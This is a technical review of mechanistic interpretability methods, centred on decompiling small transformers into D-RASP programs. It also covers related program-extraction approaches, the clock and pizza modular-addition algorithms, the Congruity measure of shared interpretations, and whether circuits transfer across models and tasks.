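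Recovering code from weights is harder than compiling code into weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used Tracr to produce many pairs of programs and weights, then trained another network to translate the weights into code. But a compiled transformer contains only the components its program needs, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out, while a trained network can spread the same computation over many more.

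Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether models that generalise this way contain such programs.

They translate models into their own dialect, D-RASP, which uses softmax attention as real transformers do. Every program starts with two variables and builds on them with four types of operation. `token` records which token is at each position, and `pos` records the position's number, both as vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

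| Operation | Part of the transformer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | Queries and keys | Scores how well position $s$ matches position $i$, as $v_q(i)^\top A\,v_k(s)$ |
| `aggregate` | Softmax and values | Adds up the scores from one or more selectors, turns them into weights and averages a variable with those weights |
| `element_wise_op` | MLP | Applies a function to the variables at one position |
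| `project` | Output layer | Turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens |

The matrix $A$ determines what counts as a match. If $A$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a token matches only copies of itself. If there is no selector, `aggregate` gives every position the same weight, so averaging `token` gives the proportion of each token. After "a a b", the result is two-thirds "a" and one-third "b".

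Huang and colleagues also prove that a restricted form of D-RASP computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP, an older dialect based on counting and comparing. Earlier work had linked C-RASP to generalisation on longer inputs, so the theory of C-RASP provides some independent predictions about which models should yield programs.

### Translating the network exactly

The translation relies on the fact that layers only ever add to the residual stream. At the input, the stream is $E\,\text{token} + P\,\text{pos}$, where $E$ and $P$ are the model's lookup tables for tokens and positions. A head in the first layer multiplies a query with two terms by a key with two terms, so its attention score splits into four selectors. The selector that matches the current token with earlier positions, for example, has the matrix

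$$A = E^\top W_Q^\top W_K P.$$

Friedman and colleagues used the same algebra to split attention scores into pairs of SAE features. Here the terms are tokens and positions, so nobody has to name them. The head then produces two new variables, a weighted average of `token` and a weighted average of `pos`. The MLP adds another variable, and the next layer repeats the process with all of these variables as inputs.

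Layer normalisation gets in the way. Transformers like GPT-2 rescale the residual stream before each head and MLP by subtracting the vector's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so the terms of the sum no longer act separately. Huang and colleagues replace it with a learned constant, which they absorb into $\gamma'$:

$$\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\;\to\;\; (x-\bar x)\,\gamma'+\beta.$$

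They prove that if this substitution changes nothing, the D-RASP program computes exactly what the transformer computes. Real models satisfy the condition only approximately, and some don't satisfy it at all.

### How fast the program grows

The exact program is far too long to read. Suppose $n$ variables describe the residual stream as it enters a layer. Each of the layer's $H$ heads makes a new average of every variable, which adds $Hn$, and the MLP adds one more:

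$$n \to (1+H)\,n + 1.$$

A model that starts with 2 variables and has four heads per layer has 11 variables after the first layer, 56 after the second and 281 after the third. A model with twelve heads in each of twelve layers, like GPT-2 small, would have about $5 \times 10^{13}$ variables.

The number of lines grows even faster, because every head needs a selector for every pair of variables. In GPT-2 small, the last layer alone would need about $10^{26}$ selectors. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer model and a four-layer model, both with four heads per layer, to find the most frequent letter in a string. The full translation has 56 lines for the one-layer model and 16,201,616 for the four-layer model. They counted lines assuming that the software gives each input variable its own MLP, so these 56 lines are unrelated to the 56 variables above. Pruning reduced both translations to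 equivalent three-line programs.

### Deleting what the model can do without

The software never writes out the full program. It prunes in three rounds, each more detailed than the one before:

1. It removes whole connections between heads and MLPs, as an ordinary circuit search does.
2. It expands the surviving connections into separate paths through the network and prunes those.
3. It splits each remaining attention score into pairs of variables and removes the pairs that don't matter.

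Every connection has a gate that stays open with a learned probability. Training minimises

$$D_{KL}(\text{original model} \,\|\, \text{pruned model}) + \lambda \times \text{expected number of open gates},$$

so a larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter program. A closed gate replaces a component's output with a constant vector, which the software also learns, choosing the constant that does the least damage. The replacement values for layer normalisation come from the same training.

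Huang and colleagues ran the pruning with many values of $\lambda$ and kept the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the model give the same answer at every scored position. This measure is quite strict for long outputs. If the two agree on 99.9% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, they fully agree on only about 90% of 100-token outputs ($0.999^{100}$).

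An MLP that combines several variables is harder to explain than one with a single input. In the second round, the software therefore tries to replace each MLP with a sum of new MLPs that each take one variable. This usually worked, and 88% of the MLP operations in the final programs have a single input.

### Replacing learned numbers with a library

Pruning shortens the program, but each line may still contain a large matrix or an unexplained MLP. The software tries to replace these with entries from a library of simple operations, which Huang and colleagues call primitives.

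The matrices in the library include "same token", "previous position", "every third position", "prefer later positions" and "treat all positions equally". The software tries them in a fixed order and accepts the first that preserves at least 95% of the match accuracy left after pruning. If none does, it trains the matrix's entries towards zeros and whole numbers to make it easier to read.

For an MLP, the software collects 20,000 inputs $x$ with their outputs $v$. For each library function $f$, it fits a matrix $C$ that minimises $\|v - C f(x)\|^2$, replaces the MLP with $C f(x)$, and measures match accuracy again. The library includes the identity and a function that "hardens" its input by setting the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. If no function reaches 90% match accuracy, the software displays sample inputs next to the outputs they promote, and a person has to spot the rule.

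A person had to read most of the operations in the published programs. The library replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations.

People also chose the library's entries, and some look tailored to the test tasks. One MLP function applies only to strings of 0s and 1s, which several of the tasks use, and "every third position" suits a task that interleaves three strings. Decision trees have the same vocabulary problem. Huang and colleagues suggest that a person who recognises a new operation in the displays could add it to the library.

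### A four-line program for brackets

One of the shortest programs comes from a model that tracks nested brackets. The strings use "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one, with at most four brackets open at once. At each position, the model must predict every token that may come next, including a marker for the end of the string. The model has one layer with two heads, so its full translation has 32 lines, while the extracted program has four.

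| Line | Code | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)` | Average all the tokens so far, with equal weights |
| 2 | `new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)` | Turn these shares into a score for each possible next token |
| 3 | `logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))` | Pass the scores on unchanged |
| 4 | `prediction = sigmoid(logits1)` | Accept every token with a positive score |

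Every string begins with a start marker. After the marker and "aab", line 1 gives shares of 1/4 for the marker, 1/2 for "a" and 1/4 for "b".

Line 2 does the actual work. It is the model's MLP, and nothing in the library matched it. Huang and colleagues looked at sample inputs and outputs and inferred three conditions:

- "a" may come next if #a − #b < 4 × #start;
- "b" may come next if #a > #b;
- the string may end if #a = #b.

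Here # is the number of times a token has occurred. The MLP receives shares instead of counts, but dividing both sides of a comparison by the length of the string doesn't change the result. The start marker occurs once, so its share can serve as a unit for measuring how many brackets are open.

| Tokens after the start marker | Share of start | Share of "a" | Share of "b" | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
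| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | "a" or end |
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | "a" or "b" |
| aaaa | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | "b" |
| aaaabbbb | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | "a" or end |

In the third row, the difference between the shares of "a" and "b" is 4/5, which is not less than 4 × 1/5, so a fifth opening bracket is ruled out.

The final program, with the learned function still in line 2, agrees with the model on 99% of strings. This figure doesn't apply to the three conditions that people inferred from the function. Those conditions also ignore order, so they would treat "ba" as balanced. This didn't matter in training because the model saw only valid strings.

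The software needed less help with a model that copies lists containing no repeated tokens. The first half of that program attaches the previous token to every position. The second half finds the position whose previous token equals the current one and copies the token from that position. This is an induction head, and the library supplied all of the program's main operations.

### Which models gave programs

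Huang and colleagues trained models on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the model that did best on long inputs. In the table, a model generalises if it was right on at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens.

| | Generalised | Of these, gave a program | Did not generalise | Of these, gave a program |
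|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were binary addition, copying strings with repeated tokens, and parity (deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s). The next table shows some of the programs, with match accuracy before and after the software replaced operations with primitives.

| Task | Lines | After pruning | After primitives |
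|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter (one-layer model) | 3 | 98% | 99% |
| Sorting numbers | 5 | 95% | 90% |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 92% | 94% |
| Copying backwards (four-layer model) | 9 | 97% | 98% |
| Counting from one number to another (one-layer model) | 10 | 90% | 92% |
| Counting from one number to another (two-layer model) | 11 | 94% | 86% |
| Three interleaved majority votes (four-layer model) | 7 | 97% | 97% |
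| Three interleaved majority votes (two-layer model) | about 20 | 92% | 80% |
| Brackets up to depth 2 | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets up to depth 4 | 4 | 100% | 99% |
| Brackets up to depth 12 | 14 | 92% | 99% |

Two of these programs met the 90% criterion after pruning but fell below it once the software inserted the primitives. The more readable version of the two-layer voting program disagrees with its model on a fifth of inputs.

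In some tasks, the programs varied less than the circuits behind them. Huang and colleagues trained ten models to find the most frequent letter, changing only the random seed. Pruning left seven different circuits, but all ten models gave the same program, because a program doesn't record which head or layer performs each step. Programs were less consistent in other tasks, such as copying lists with no repeated pairs of tokens, where seven models gave four different programs.

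These repeated runs also weaken the link between generalisation and decompilation. Across the eight algorithmic tasks, 56 of 80 models generalised and 56 gave programs, but at least three models in each group were not in the other. For the counting task, only one of the ten models generalised or gave a program.

### No program, or none found?

Huang and colleagues argue that models that fail on longer inputs probably rely on many special cases, so there is no short program to find. They therefore see the failure to extract one as a finding about transformers rather than a defect of the method.

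Some of their evidence supports this. When they restored the original layer normalisation, most of the models they had failed to decompile still needed a large share of their connections, so normalisation was not the only obstacle. They also cite the language of strings that end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s. The model generalised perfectly to longer strings, but decompilation produced no program, and earlier theoretical work had shown that C-RASP cannot express this language.

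A program also had to match the model's behaviour on long inputs, where a model that doesn't generalise makes erratic mistakes. To test whether this requirement caused the failures, Huang and colleagues took six models that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tried to match them only on those lengths. They could now decompile three of the models, but the other three still failed, with match accuracies near zero. The three successes show that a model can follow a short program on the inputs it handles well without generalising beyond them.

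The harder cases are models that generalise but from which the method extracts no program. The model for brackets up to depth 3 was right on every test string, yet extraction failed at the layer normalisation step. A short program for the task exists, because changing the 4 to a 3 in the conditions for depth 4 gives a correct procedure for depth 3. The model may work differently, or it may follow that program in a way that depends on normalisation, which would prevent the method from extracting it.

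Huang and colleagues accept that their method could miss a program for this reason but say it "appears to be uncommon". They are testing the conjecture that models that generalise contain short programs. If that is true, the method missed programs in up to 5 of 14 formal languages, which is difficult to reconcile with misses being uncommon. Some models must generalise without containing a short program if the method rarely misses one.

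Models that implement known programs could help settle this. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes collections of 121 and 86 RASP programs, along with a way to make compiled transformers' weights resemble trained ones. Running the decompiler on such models would show how often it misses a program that exists.

Even in the successful cases, the program may work differently from the model, because match accuracy compares only their final answers. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by building the program from the model's own weights. But their last stage trains the remaining matrices on the task itself, and for brackets up to depth 12, the program's task accuracy rose from 92% to 100% after pruning. Some of the gain in match accuracy may therefore have come from learning the task better. The four axioms would be a stricter test because they also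 compare intermediate values.

### Programs from recurrent networks

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a fixed-size state from each step to the next. MIPS first converts the states into whole numbers. This turns the network into a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. MIPS then searches for a short formula that reproduces the table and writes that formula as Python code.

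Parity shows why this suits recurrent networks. A network can solve it with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", switching between them at every 1. The formula state XOR input reproduces all four entries of the table. A transformer has no single state to tabulate, because it can attend to every earlier position.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, then a leading language model, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. MIPS learned its programs without human-written code, which Michaud and colleagues see as its main attraction.

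### Training a transformer to be a program

Another option is to design the transformer so that it converts directly into code. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) kept the residual stream as a set of separate named variables. Each attention head follows an explicit matching rule, and each MLP works like a lookup table. A head can mix several possible rules or inputs during training, but it is gradually forced to settle on one. Software then prints the result as Python. They found that these models performed poorly on longer inputs and that the programs could still be complicated.

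*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with the Discrete Transformer. Training also pushes this model towards discrete choices, and the extraction step then uses hypothesis tests and symbolic regression, a search for formulas that fit data. Unlike Huang and colleagues' method, neither of these approaches can explain an ordinary, already trained transformer.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) retested the 2023 design on nine tasks. Earlier studies had reported the share of output tokens that were right, which can hide how rarely the whole answer is right. On addition, the best model in the first round of tests got 75% of tokens right but only 3% of complete answers. On ranking values by frequency, the figures were 83% and 16%. Accuracy also fell when the model's choices were made discrete. At one point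 in training, an addition model got 90.5% of complete answers right, but the program extracted from it at that moment got only 14.2%.

Having the code made some errors easy to explain. One program had to label each item in a list with the number of times it occurs. It scored 100% on the test sample but answered "six" for a list of seven 4s. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no label for seven, because no training example had needed one. After Lee, Oozeer and Quirke added examples with higher counts, all five retrained models were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

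The frequency-ranking programs were much harder to understand. Each has more than 2,000 lines of Python and 96 learned components. In one case, the program correctly counted four 4s but weighted that count in a way that made it list 4 twice. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke could trace individual mistakes like this but did not work out the full ranking algorithm.

A logic solver could also search a program for errors that a test sample can miss, but the search time grew quickly with input length. For a program that counts how many values share the same frequency, the solver needed about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven and had not finished length eight after eight hours.

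## Whether the methods carry over to other models and tasks

Huang and colleagues extracted their programs from small transformers that they had trained for one task each. Someone analyzing a different model might hope to reuse any of four things.

| What might transfer | What transfer would mean |
|---|---|
| The procedure | Repeating the same steps on a new model produces a good explanation |
| A trained tool | An encoder, SAE or probe trained on one model works on another without retraining |
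| The location of a component | The head or neuron that matters in one case also matters in another |
| The explanation | Two networks, or one network on two tasks, compute their answers in the same way |

An explanation can transfer between models even when the circuit's location does not. When Huang and colleagues trained ten models to find the most frequent letter, the circuits differed but the program was always the same.

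### Trained tools

Katzy and colleagues trained AP-MAE encoders on the attention patterns of StarCoder2 models. When they applied an encoder to a StarCoder2 model it wasn't trained on, its loss was 7% to 40% higher than that of the model's own encoder. The test varied only the size of the language model, so it doesn't show whether the encoders would carry over to English text, longer inputs or a Llama model.

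An SAE is harder to reuse than an attention-pattern encoder because it takes in activation vectors whose length and directions are specific to one layer of one model. Paulo and Belrose found that even two SAEs trained on the same layer can differ in many of their features.

Hayes and colleagues' Python programs are more portable because they take text as input and an analyst can score them against any attention head.

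### Clock and pizza

Researchers often use modular addition to study whether explanations transfer. In modular addition, sums wrap around as they do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this with sines and cosines, and Palumbo and colleagues later tested that explanation. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on sums modulo 59 and described two algorithms.

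Both algorithms place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$, $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number. The "clock" adds the two angles and compares the result with the angle of each candidate answer $c$. The "pizza" averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and finds the slice that contains it. Their logits are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

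The pizza's extra factor depends on the difference between the two inputs. On a 12-hour dial with $k = 1$, these three sums all have the answer 1:

| Sum | Clock's logit for 1 | Pizza's logit for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |

If the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, their midpoint is the centre of the circle and the pizza algorithm's logits are all zero. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

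The two networks had the same task and data and differed mainly in their attention, which was constant in the pizza network and learned as usual in the clock network. The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which learned attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily. For each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the pizza network's logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

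Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and pizza algorithms are different mechanisms. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network from the 2023 study and grouped all the first-layer neurons by $k$, analysing each group as a whole. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed the disc that the pizza algorithm predicts.

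Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 models of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, the two numbers were usually equal or close together. The distributions for the two kinds of attention were nearly the same, though statistically distinguishable. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. A design that kept the two inputs separate formed a torus instead of a disc, but the disc is a linear projection of that torus.

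A more abstract description covers all of these networks. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the networks do something similar to an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number from 0 to 90 with remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13 must be 10. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a group of neighbouring values on that circle, and the network combines several circles to single out one answer. The number of circles it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

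Whether an explanation transfers between these networks therefore depends on how detailed it is. The shared description identifies the kind of procedure both networks follow, but an analyst would still need something like the 2023 formulas to predict their errors. When only one circle was left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

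In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) restricted most of a network's weights to −1 and +1, hoping that it would learn a simpler, discrete algorithm for addition modulo 113. The network learned the same kind of periodic structure as an ordinary network, but with more noise. Li did not determine which algorithm it used.

Changing the task from addition to multiplication required a different analysis. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that earlier work found no clear sparse structure in the frequencies of networks trained on modular multiplication. The paper instead uses a basis suited to multiplication, related to writing each number as a power of a fixed number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get $3^6$, which is 1. An analyst who kept the addition basis could easily have concluded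 that the network had no readable algorithm.

One explanation can cover several tasks in a language model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a study by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B used a single base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and 24-hour times. Someone who knew only the toy networks might have looked for a separate 12-step circle for months.

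### Deciding whether two networks share an interpretation

Researchers worked out the clock and pizza algorithms before comparing them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva try to compare two networks without interpreting either one.

They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation describes it correctly. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. To allow for degrees, Sun and Toneva measure the distance between the two sets of implementations, $I_1$ and $I_2$:

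$$d_{\text{interp}} = \max\Big(\sup_{F \in I_1}\inf_{G \in I_2} d(F,G),\ \sup_{G \in I_2}\inf_{F \in I_1} d(F,G)\Big).$$

This is the Hausdorff distance, roughly the furthest that any network in one set lies from its nearest counterpart in the other. The interpretations are $\varepsilon$-approximately equivalent if this distance is below $\varepsilon$.

Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, Congruity, works with samples.

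1. Find components in each network that don't matter for the task.
2. Make variants of each network by changing those components, for example by inserting their outputs from another prompt. The variants should keep the original interpretation.
3. Compare two variants of the first network with one variant of the second. Score 1 if the two from the first network are at least as similar to each other as the first of them is to the variant from the second network, and 0 otherwise.
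4. Repeat the comparison with the networks' roles exchanged, and run both comparisons for $n$ rounds.

Similarity here means how well a linear map can predict one network's hidden activations from the other's, in both directions. If $s$ is the total score, then

$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If the two networks are indistinguishable, a network's own variant should be closer about half the time, so $s$ is about 10 and Congruity is about 1. If the network's own variant is always closer, $s$ is 20 and Congruity is 0. If $s$ is 14, Congruity is 0.6.

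Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on networks with known programs. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. The networks had 2 to 6 layers and 2 to 8 heads per layer, and all were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The 0.43 average may include comparisons of a program with itself.

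The next test used IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier circuit studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. With ten variants per model and 200 sentences, Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The high scores within families are notable because variants of one network share nearly all their weights, which should make them easy to tell apart from another network's variants. Sun and Toneva suggest that an analyst could therefore interpret Pythia-160M instead of Pythia-2.8B on this task.

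But the IOI test can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the model family. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and in how they encode position, which could make their activations harder to map onto each other. Comparing two models from different families that use the same algorithm would be a better test. Two cross-family pairs (Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small) also scored higher than the rest, and it is unclear why.

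The same algorithm can compare two tasks in one model. Sun and Toneva used 100 ordinary sentences to compare how GPT-2 labels parts of speech with how it predicts different kinds of next token. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens. It was no different from this for articles and prepositions, but clearly higher for closing brackets, closing quotation marks and sentence-ending punctuation. The higher scores are plausible because these tokens depend heavily on grammar, but they show a degree of similarity, not a shared algorithm.

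Sun and Toneva also prove how far similar activations can support a claim about interpretations. In simplified form, their bounds are

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - e}{L+1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + e'.$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the networks' activations, $L$ limits how sharply the activations can change when the circuit changes, and $e$ and $e'$ collect error terms, including the difference between the networks' outputs. Each $\kappa$ is the greatest distance between any two implementations of one interpretation. A vague interpretation, such as "finds the right name", has a large $\kappa$ because its implementations can be very different. The upper bound is then too loose to show that two networks share anything more specific.

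A person still has to choose the task, the prompts and the measure of similarity. The choice of components to change also sets how detailed the comparison is. Sun and Toneva point out that finding unimportant components one at a time takes less computation than finding a whole circuit. But a component can look unimportant alone and still matter when others fail, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. If two networks share an interpretation, someone still has to work out what it is.

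### Components that recur

A head's number has no meaning in a separately trained model, because nothing in training fixes which head takes on which role. When researchers call a component universal, they usually mean that its role recurs across models. The best-known example is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022 and researchers have since found in many transformers. An analyst can locate induction heads in a new model by computing the induction score for every head.

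*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared training runs of Pythia-14M with different random seeds. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at roughly the same stage of training in each run.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked the IOI circuit through training and across model sizes. Individual heads changed, sometimes late in training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models used more components. The paper concludes that circuits from small models can be informative about larger ones, which fits the high Congruity among Pythia models.

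More recent evidence makes the circuits themselves look less informative. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They scored components separately with two methods, RelP and EAP-IG. EAP-IG is a version of attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits.

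| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Whole components recurred from prompt to prompt, but they were not specific to the task. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, and with RelP by 5.4 points more. Removing a task's own neurons did much more damage than removing another task's, but few neurons recurred across prompts.

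Part of the overlap comes from using heads and MLPs as the units. Gemma 2 2B has 234 of these, including 26 MLPs, and a prompt's circuit contains about 23. In the EAP-IG circuits of the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the components were MLPs. Any two sets of 23 MLPs from the 26 must share at least 20, whatever the tasks are.

The scoring method affected which components a circuit contained more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23%. An analyst who finds different circuits in two models should therefore first check that the same method produced both. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through training and found that reuse of components across prompts peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined.

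Studies that look only at attention heads find more differences between tasks. *K-MSHC* (2025) found that the most important heads in Gemma-9B overlapped very little between tasks, although tasks sometimes shared less important heads. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines heads behind a model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt. Searches on different relations returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly shared a subset that also worked for other relations.

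A head that appears in two circuits may do a different job in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that a shared head may respond to different facts in each task and affect later components differently. An analyst would have to test the head's role again for each task.

### Prompt wording and input length

Changing the prompt can also change the circuit, even when the task stays the same. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared two ways of prompting a model for the same task, one of them with instructions. On average, 73% of the heads that represent the task in words were common to both. The study counted only heads that were consistently active when the model answered correctly, so the overlap may be lower when a prompt fails.

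*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes work by Nainani and colleagues, who varied the IOI prompt and found that the model reused the circuit but added connections from the input. In the 2026 paper's own test, heads selected on symbolic prompts still had an effect on prompts in ordinary language. Both kinds of prompt required a yes/no answer, so the heads that affected both might combine the evidence or only prepare the answer.

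Huang and colleagues note that circuits are also usually tied to particular input lengths and templates. Their programs avoid the dependence on length only when the model itself generalises to longer inputs.

### What would have to change for a current large model

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's input vector. Many newer models instead use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The attention score becomes $q_i^\top R_{j-i}\,k_j$, where the rotation $R$ depends on the distance between the two tokens. A score from Friedman and colleagues' attention rules would then differ at every distance. Huang and colleagues' translation relies on GPT-2's separate position vectors, so it would have to handle position differently. They chose this older design because the theory of generalisation to longer inputs is best developed for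 it.

Methods that read the finished attention pattern or switch components off don't have this problem. Researchers have used them on several models with rotary encodings, including StarCoder2 and Llama. The method Lee, Belinkov and colleagues use to find the directions a head compares has also worked on such models.

In grouped attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer but eight sets, so changing one set affects four heads. To test a single head, an analyst has to intervene on its query, pattern or output instead.

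Sparse attention lets each position attend to only some of the earlier ones. A weight of zero may then mean that the head could not attend to a token. If the model learns which tokens to make available, that selection also needs explaining. StarCoder2 limits attention to the most recent 4,096 tokens, but Katzy and colleagues used 256-token inputs, which were too short for the limit to matter.

**Mixture-of-experts layers** replace one MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A neuron may be inactive because its rule is false or because the router sent the token to other experts, so a decision tree would also need questions about routing. If a router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts and uses them equally, each expert processes one token in 16, so the analyst needs about 16 times as much text to observe the same number of tokens per neuron.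 Gradient-based estimates such as attribution patching can also miss the sudden change when an intervention causes the router to send a token to a different expert. None of the openly documented language models in the table at the end of this section has mixture-of-experts layers.

Two further obstacles, layer normalisation and vocabulary size, are specific to program extraction. Huang and colleagues cite evidence from Baroni and colleagues that fine-tuning can adapt language models to a linear replacement for layer normalisation with little loss of performance, but the extracted program would then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original. Vocabulary size is harder to avoid. A rule that matches tokens with tokens needs a matrix with a row and a column for every token, or about 2.5 billion entries for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

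### Storing patterns for long inputs

An attention pattern for $n$ tokens has $n(n+1)/2$ entries on and below the diagonal, which is 32,896 entries for 256 tokens and about 5 billion for 100,000 tokens. At two bytes per entry, one pattern for the longer input takes up 10 gigabytes. Llama 3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so storing all of their patterns for that input would take about 10 terabytes.

The queries and keys for the same input would take up only about 33 gigabytes (1,024 sets of queries and 256 shared sets of keys, each with 128 entries per token). An analyst who saved them could compute just the final token's row in each of the 1,024 heads, about 205 megabytes in total.

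Sorting whole patterns would still be difficult. With patches the size of AP-MAE's, a 100,000-token pattern would have about 4.9 million patches instead of 36. Shrinking the pattern to 256 × 256 would put about 390 tokens into each row and column, so a line one token wide could disappear.

### The methods compared

The table lists what researchers have tested so far. Sizes are numbers of parameters unless stated otherwise.

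| Method | Models tested | Largest | Tasks | What a person supplied | What was shown to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-pattern encoder (Katzy and colleagues) | StarCoder2 | 15B | Restoring Java code | Tasks, names for patterns | Reconstruction across three model sizes, with higher loss |
| Attention rules (Friedman and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | 124M | Predicting SAE features | Cutoffs, names for features | No second model tested; rules worked less well in later layers |
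| Programs for heads (Hayes and colleagues) | Four, including GPT-2 small and Llama-3B | At least 3B | Predicting attention in simple stories | Texts, program format, score | Programs fitted heads other than their own |
| Directions a head compares (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues) | Toy heads, Qwen 3-4B, Llama 3.1-8B | 8B | Matching properties, such as category | Properties, matching pairs | The procedure, from toy heads to language models |
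| QK attribution (Kamath and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published | Single prompts | Prompts, reading of features | The procedure, across several prompts |
| Decision trees (Singh and colleagues; Zhang) | Two Othello models | About 25M | Legal moves | Questions about the board | The procedure, with new questions and units |
| Agent HyVE (Khan and colleagues) | Small transformers, Llama-3-8B | 8B | Explaining known circuits | The circuit | The procedure, with results that depended on the agent's language model |
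| Program extraction (Huang and colleagues) | Small GPT-2-style models | Four layers, among the programs described | 28 algorithmic and formal-language tasks | Library, reading of unmatched operations | The program across random seeds, on some tasks |
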